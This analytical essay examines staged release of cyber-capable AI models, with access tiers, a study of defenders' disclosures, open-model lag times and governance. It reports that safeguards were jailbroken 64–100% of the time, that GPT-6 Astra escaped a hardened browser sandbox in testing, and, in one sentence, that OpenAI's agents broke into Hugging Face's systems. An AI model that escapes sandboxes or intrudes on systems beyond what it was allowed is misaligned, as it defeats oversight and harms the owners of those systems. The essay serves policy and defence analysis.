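OpenAI admitted far more defenders from the start. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which loosens safeguards for people who verify their identity. A week after the Glasswing announcement, it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) objects to any attempt "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and argues for objective criteria such as identity checks.

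Wider access helps small teams that would never be invited to join Glasswing, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one is stolen that year is about 5% with 50 accounts and more than 99% with 5,000.

In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red provides specialised models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the models on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its filters on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue therefore allows defensive work such as reviewing code and testing patches, but help with building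 attacks is almost entirely limited to Red. Since 1 September, individuals in either tier have had to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in.

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, in a similar way. On 1 September the company rated it "Critical" for cyber risk, a level no earlier model had reached. A model can qualify by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and building working exploits for them without human help. In one test, Astra escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards.

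OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and promised paying ChatGPT customers access "in the coming days" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)), so the head start on the general model was a matter of days. Access for advanced security work went first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue users.

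In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch the rest. It warned that these checks might also interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defense.

Anthropic later moved closer to OpenAI's approach. On 6 October it opened three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for, and it began moving Glasswing members into one of them.

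### Measuring the effect on partners

Disclosures rose almost everywhere in 2026, so a rise among Glasswing partners doesn't by itself show that the programme worked. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) tried to isolate the effect of access using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group that got access with the change in a group that didn't.

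Suppose partners go from 30 disclosures a month to 90, while firms without access go from 10 to 15, a 50% increase. If the partners' disclosures would also have grown by 50% without access, they would have reached 45, so access doubled them. This estimate depends on the assumption of equal growth.

Mosk compared the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and many router makers. Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could join Glasswing. The data cover all 176,384 CVE records published from January 2024 to October 2026, plus 720 entries that appear only in China's national database. The main comparison uses the six months on either side of the launch.

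Relative to the Chinese firms, partners' disclosures rose by about 120%. The average partner made 29 disclosures a month before the launch, so this means about 36 more a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as disclosures of those that a test can confirm, so the model was evidently useful to partners for more than memory errors.

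The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, so partners also don't seem to have been clearing out old reports.

Mosk repeated the comparison in several ways.

| Comparison | Change in partners' disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | about +120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese firms that Mosk identified by name | about +90% |
| All 267, allowing for the partners' own earlier trend | about +100% |
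| 26 large firms outside China, up to May 2026 | about +40% |
| All 267, with an invented launch date a year earlier | about −3% |

The invented launch in April 2025 is a check on the method. No real launch happened then, so the estimate should be close to zero, and it is. Leaving out any single partner still gives a rise of about 100% or more, so the main result doesn't depend on Microsoft or Google alone.

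The 40% estimate deserves as much attention as the 120% estimate because it compares the partners with large firms outside China. Those firms could use the same public AI models as the partners, so they are a better guide to what the partners would have done without Mythos Preview. The 40% isn't clearly different from zero by the usual statistical test, but it covers only the first two months after the launch, when the gap between the partners and Chinese firms was also smaller than it later became. The comparison group includes Cloudflare, which was already using Mythos Preview by May, so the estimate understates the effect.

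The comparison with Chinese firms is probably biased in the other direction. It runs until September, and Fable 5 was available outside China for most of that time. Chinese firms couldn't use Fable 5 or OpenAI's models, so in the later months the estimate reflects access to American AI in general as well as membership of Glasswing.

China's disclosure rules had been in force since 2021, and Mosk found no sign that the authorities tightened them around the launch, so they are a smaller problem for the comparison than they might seem. Chinese firms' recorded vulnerabilities rose from 157 a month to 193. But a single independent issuer, VulDB, supplies 44% of these firms' CVE records. It issued 172 for Chinese products in April and only 18 in July, before recovering in August. That dip lowered the Chinese count while the partners' count was climbing, which exaggerates the difference between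 them.

The partners' early use of the model, by contrast, makes the later rise in their disclosures look smaller. The main estimate counts March as a month before access, but their disclosures had already nearly doubled that month, which raises the starting point.

The clearest evidence that the model itself mattered is the rise in vulnerabilities found by partners' own security teams. The average partner published about four of these per month before access and 32 per month afterwards. This increase accounts for only about a third of the total rise in partners' disclosures, or two fifths on a broader count. Reports from outsiders also roughly tripled, although outsiders didn't have Mythos Preview. Part of the total rise therefore has some other cause, such as more people searching well-known products with public AI tools.

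CVE records also miss much of what partners found. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs by May but published no CVE records in April or May and about one a month from June to September. Many of the bugs were probably in systems that only Cloudflare runs, where a public record would be of little use. By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities and had not yet disclosed most of them. Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month from the 13 firms studied. The two figures cover different groups, but the gap is large enough to suggest a substantial backlog of undisclosed vulnerabilities.

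### Repairs and attacks

The extra disclosures didn't noticeably slow repairs. Mosk found that partners fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative about as quickly as before, relative to other vendors. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions also kept shipping fixes for partners' flaws at the same pace, a median of one day.

Both measures include only flaws that have been fixed and disclosed, so a partner's repair times could look normal while its backlog grew. The records also end with the vendor's fix, so the study can't show whether partners' customers fell further behind as more patches arrived.

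The share of partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month was 1.4% before the launch, and afterward it fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms. More disclosures could have led to more attacks, because attackers learn from each one where to look. Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established. Security companies usually detect attacks on Chinese products months later than attacks on partners' products, so the comparison is based on few cases.

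The share of partners' flaws that attackers exploited fell because partners disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited didn't change relative to the large firms outside China. Before the launch, partners published about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.9%, within three months. If disclosures rise by two thirds and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to about 1.1%.

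Mosk concludes in the abstract that the model helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. There is no evidence that attackers used the additional flaws, but they might not have used them without Glasswing either. If partners were removing flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited, the number of zero-days in their products should eventually fall, but it hadn't by September. Attackers had probably developed most of that period's zero-days before the launch. Partners' products also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect within six months. The figures rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall.

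The study also provides an early check on EPSS, the system that predicts which flaws attackers will use. EPSS rated the additional flaws about as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, but attackers don't seem to have exploited them. So far, it seems to have overrated these flaws. One might have feared the opposite error, since AI can make flaws easier to exploit. But early scores depend heavily on a flaw's general features, and attackers may still exploit these flaws later.

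### What happened to outside researchers

Large software companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws, and Glasswing gave those outsiders a new competitor. Mosk followed 7,237 external researchers and teams credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers who had never worked on it, after adjusting for earlier differences between the groups. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other vendors outside China. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month, so they seem to have moved their work to other vendors' code.

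That could benefit software that Glasswing didn't reach, but the numbers are small. Among the 981 researchers who had worked mostly on partners' code, the decline amounts to about one fewer flaw per researcher every two years. Their reports on that code had also been drifting down during 2025, so some of the 57% decline may be unrelated to the launch.

Partners received more outside reports despite the decline among established researchers, because newcomers with no credits in 2024 more than made up for it. The number of flaws in partners' code that only newcomers found quadrupled. Newcomers with public AI tools, as well as the partners' own teams, may therefore have found flaws before experienced researchers could. The two effects are hard to separate because both groups began searching more in the same months.

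## Is staged release warranted?

Project Glasswing's partners disclosed more flaws and kept fixing them at their usual pace, but nobody has shown that this prevented attacks. The argument for letting selected defenders use such a model first has three premises:

1. Defenders gain more from having the model first than attackers can gain meanwhile with the tools they already have.
2. The lead time is long enough for defenders to find flaws, repair them and install the fixes.
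3. Excluding everyone else does less harm than the delay prevents.

The argument depends on all three, because partners gain little from finding thousands of flaws if they can't fix them before attackers get a similar model.

### Where the idea comes from

Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) described an alternative to publishing a model's parameters, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it remotely. The developer can then limit what users do, and users can't remove the limits by modifying the model. Staged release depends on this kind of control, because a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

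Staged release gives less control over a capability as more developers learn to build similar models. Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues therefore argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that society also has to reduce the harm from capabilities that have already spread. They distinguish three kinds of measures: those that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against it and those that remedy the damage. For example, a hospital can defend its record system by patching it, and can remedy the damage from an attack by restoring the records from a backup.

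After a leading developer first reaches a dangerous capability, some time passes before it becomes cheap and widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She argues for using it to prepare, since trying to stop the spread for good would probably fail and would require intrusive controls.

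*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applied this to cybersecurity under the name "differential access". It proposes three levels: promoting access to low-risk tools, managing access to riskier ones, and denying the most dangerous to everyone except selected defenders. Glasswing resembles the strictest level, and OpenAI's programme for verified users resembles the middle one.

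### How long the lead lasts

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four months after Anthropic announced Glasswing. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested for Anthropic how often GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could build a complete attack. On flaws in browser engines, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a gap small enough to be chance. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past those of the Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from that contrast, but people who download a model can usually remove its safeguards anyway.

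Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones on tests that cover more skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, in January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models match closed models' scores on twelve security benchmarks about eight months later, with a range of 5.4 to 10 months.

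Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, was about as far behind. It was released in June, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found its cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

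The estimates differ partly because attackers don't need every skill that a benchmark average covers. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Mosk gives a score of 57.2% for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model. So GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in this skill, but not with its June successor, Mythos 5, which scored 78.0%.

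The average lag of open models would have been a poor basis for planning. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. Adding the usual lag of six to eight months would have given Glasswing's partners more than a year before open models caught up, but on the exploit tests they had about four months. AISI had warned in July that its figures didn't predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's jump. Open models can also improve abruptly. Kimi K3, which had overtaken GLM-5.2, scored 32% on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it, and within weeks GLM-5.3 scored more than 20 points higher.

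Defenders can lose their lead before a comparable open model appears if attackers steal or buy access to a restricted one. The lead can last longer if attackers are slow to adopt new tools.

### What fits into four or eight months

The typical software vendor in the Zero Day Initiative's records takes 96 to 119 days to fix a reported flaw. Four months (about 122 days) leaves 3 to 26 days to install the fix, and eight months leaves 124 to 147 days.

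The table also includes Chrome, a faster vendor, which fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026. The table is based on the assumptions that defenders report the flaw on their first day with the model and that machines update themselves as fast as those in the study of silent updates, half of which had the patch after 27 days.

| Lead time | Days to repair | Days left for installation | Machines patched in time |
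|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 96–119 | 3–26 | 7–49% |
| 4 months | 36–45 | 77–86 | 86–89% |
| 8 months | 96–119 | 124–147 | 96–98% |
| 8 months | 36–45 | 198–207 | over 99% |

A four-month lead is enough for a browser but too short for much other software. If defenders take a month to find the flaw, the typical vendor won't even have a patch when the lead ends.

The table's estimates are optimistic in other ways too. Half of all fixes take longer than the median, and many machines don't update themselves. The repair times also leave out flaws that nobody fixes. The team in the earlier example fixes 15 flaws a month, so it would repair 60 in four months and 120 in eight, while the new tool exposes 900.

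Flaws still open when defenders lose their lead become harder to repair safely, because attackers can then use a similar model to turn patches into attacks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that one of GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 in computing and could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a certain web page. Defenders with early access should therefore start with exposed software that updates slowly, because it needs the most time.

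### Whom a delay protects

A delay slows attackers, but it also slows every defender without early access. Suppose that with the new model, attackers use 10% of the remaining flaws each month and owners fix 25%. Without it, attackers use 1% and owners fix 5%. The table shows the share of flaws that attackers eventually use if everyone gets the model at once and if partners get it four months early.

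| Owner of the software | Everyone gets it at once | Partners first, attackers have only older tools | Partners first, attackers already have a similar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 29% | 13% | 29% |
| Excluded | 29% | 26% | 46% |

Staged release makes even the owners excluded from early access slightly safer if attackers have only older tools, because the delay hinders attackers more than it hinders those owners. But if attackers already have a similar model, the delay doesn't help partners and leaves the excluded owners much worse off.

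In general, exclusion hurts an owner if it slows the owner's repairs by a larger factor than the delay slows attackers. In this example, the excluded owners repair five times more slowly without the model, so exclusion hurts them unless the delay slows attackers more than fivefold.

An owner whose repairs depend mainly on people loses less from exclusion. A volunteer project with a year's backlog won't fix many more flaws just because a model finds them, so almost any delay for attackers helps it. A company that could fix its own code quickly but doesn't know where the flaws are loses the most. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that the first premise depends on what attackers can already use.

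### Objections and replies

**Open models make restriction futile.** Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. PHP2Shell and several other critical flaws then emerged in what people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it" and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

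Lambert had expected a leak to speed up the rise in attacks without causing a sudden jump in risk. But staged release is only meant to slow that rise. Lbath and colleagues conclude that restriction delays the spread of these capabilities "by months only", which counts more against a permanent restriction than a temporary one. The events of October don't show how useful those months were. Attacks rose soon after GLM-5.3 came out, but no source attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents.

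**Large American firms gain an advantage.** All twelve launch partners are headquartered in the United States. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control because it distributes an important technology along geopolitical lines, even though a private company imposed it.

The partners' customers also benefit, since a fix for Windows or Chrome protects users everywhere. But partners still have a commercial advantage if their products are safer than those of rivals who couldn't use the model. Depending on a few suppliers is risky even for those they admit. Pesoli and colleagues warn that defenders can't safely rely on a few leading developers for cost, access and independent checking, and the June shutdown of Mythos 5 showed how suddenly access can end. Developers could reduce the unfairness by publishing their admission criteria and requiring partners to report flaws in shared components.

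**Staged release leaves excluded countries and small maintainers exposed.** People in many countries use equipment from Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei, so barring those firms leaves some of their foreign customers less safe. Giving the firms the model would remove this risk but also help the Chinese state, because Chinese law requires them to report the flaws they find to the government within two days. Without wider access, partners can still find and report flaws in the open-source components that Chinese firms use.

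Small maintainers are easier to help. They mostly lack time, so a tested patch or a paid reviewer would help many of them more than early access to a model.

**Developers judge how dangerous their own models are.** According to Anthropic, no public test of exploit-building was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's ability when the company decided to restrict the model. Outsiders had to rely largely on the company's own examples. Anthropic's motives were mixed, since calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but holding it back loses sales.

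Later tests supported the claim about capability. Mosk reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, and that no model could solve any of them a year earlier. Such tests can confirm that a model is dangerous, but not that two months of restriction is better than one or six. An outside test before release would at least keep the developer from being the only judge of the danger.

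**Delaying a model's release withholds a tool from defenders.** Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the code, so they can search it for flaws before releasing it. Attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because the developer can watch and block them and because open models are only a few months behind. Saxe therefore wants closed models to be widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

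Having more defenders helps only if they act in time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Saxe also argued that AI tools for deceiving people had existed for years without transforming attackers' operations. He said this in July, before attacks by people using AI agents rose in the autumn.

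Saxe's policy also depends on effective monitoring. In May, Anthropic still thought that no company had strong enough safeguards, but by June it considered its own sufficient for Fable 5. If both judgements were right, Saxe's objection was weak in April but became stronger as the safeguards improved.

The Next Web also reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. This shows that defenders outside a restricted programme would lose a tool they can use if open models were restricted too, though one case can't show that open models help defenders more than attackers.

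### Six ways to release a model

| Design | What it needs to work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | Enough time for repair and installation | The date arrives before the fixes do |
| Release tied to measured repair | Trustworthy counts of flaws found, fixed and installed | The backlog never clears, or a rival releases first |
| Access for verified users | Identity checks, monitoring and secure accounts | Thieves take over an account, or honest users can't qualify |
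| Safeguards on a public model | Filters that can tell attack from defence | A jailbreak, or too many refusals of legitimate work |
| Repair tools first | Maintainers with time to review patches | A proposed fix reveals the flaw |
| Immediate release | Defenders who act faster than attackers | Attackers reach slow owners first |

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for a fixed two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and gave selected partners access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had before publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

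Two weeks is far too short for most repairs. Z.ai listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects when it announced the model, or about nine per project. A short delay helps more when it extends a lead that defenders already have. For a vendor with typical repair times, adding two weeks to a four-month lead raises the share of machines patched in time from 7–49% to 35–64%.

Tying release to repair seems more sensible, because the restriction then lasts as long as the danger. But the backlog in the worked example takes 15 years to clear, and no rival would wait that long. The developer and its partners would also report on their own progress, and either might have a reason to misstate it. A workable version would count only serious flaws in the most exposed software, have an outsider check the count, and set a deadline for release. For example, the developer could release the model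 once partners have fixed 80% of those flaws and most users have installed the fixes, or after six months, whichever comes first.

Verified access and safeguards on a public model can continue after the early period ends. Both are widely used, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurements of whether identity checks reduce misuse. Developers rarely publish how many attackers they turned away, so this lack of evidence doesn't mean the checks fail. Neither verified access nor safeguards work for open weights. AISI notes that once people can download a model, its developer can never again monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

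Releasing repair tools first would directly address the bottleneck in fixing flaws. In May, Anthropic offered customers' security teams the software that its partners had used to map code, sort findings and write reports. The software was offered for use with Anthropic's public models, so such tools can help even people who never get the restricted model. But a model that can repair a flaw can usually find it too, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. A developer could limit the tool to flaws already confirmed, but an attacker could still learn about a flaw from its patch.

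Immediate release makes sense when attackers already have an equally capable model. Once people could download GLM-5.3, withholding Mythos Preview from careful defenders provided very little protection, at least against exploit development. Mythos 5 was still well ahead of GLM-5.3, so the argument for restricting it was stronger.

Restricting Mythos Preview in April was reasonable because attackers had nothing comparable and Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted. But the delay could help protect only software that its owners could repair and update quickly, such as browsers and cloud services, and not the systems in most hospitals or power stations. This supports a short period of early access, with money and tools for repair, followed by wider access as safeguards improve. Once attackers can download a comparable model, these reasons no longer support keeping the restricted one from most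 defenders.

### Who decides

In April, Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos Preview. On 12 June, a government order led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Z.ai gave its paying subscribers GLM-5.2 the next day and published the weights three days after that. A government that can stop an American company's model within days still can't stop people from using a Chinese model they have already downloaded.

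American policy has mostly dealt with closed models. The Next Web reported that an earlier voluntary White House framework reviewed some closed models for cyber risk but didn't seem to cover open ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban in the summer and decided against it.

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could check whether a company follows its own release policy and counts repairs honestly. But the commitments are voluntary, and Z.ai is not among the six companies.

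A law could give the government more say over model releases. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording that overrides some state laws.

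A court would protect developers from an order like the one in June. But the test of imminent catastrophe suits an emergency better than a staged release. A model that helps many attackers a little more each month may do great damage without meeting that test, and a court case could easily outlast a four-month lead. A narrower rule could require developers to give defenders and government testers early access for a fixed period whenever a model passes an agreed threshold. Companies would know in advance how long the delay would last, and nobody would have to prove that a disaster was close.

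Any such threshold would still leave political choices open, such as which countries and companies count as defenders. Kristoffersen (2026) cautions in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* that the word "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about them.

### The next lead is already running

On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the network was hardened and had no planted way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

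The test favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company might notice and stop the intrusion. But in April, Mythos Preview had only just become the first model to beat the institute's smaller, weakly defended network. Attackers who obtain a model like Astra would therefore have a much more capable tool than GLM-5.3.

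OpenAI began giving GPT-6 Astra to selected defenders on 3 September. If open-weight models again take four to eight months to catch up, a comparable one will appear between January and May 2027. A typical vendor that received a report on the first day of early access would release its patch between 8 and 31 December, and its customers would then have to install it.
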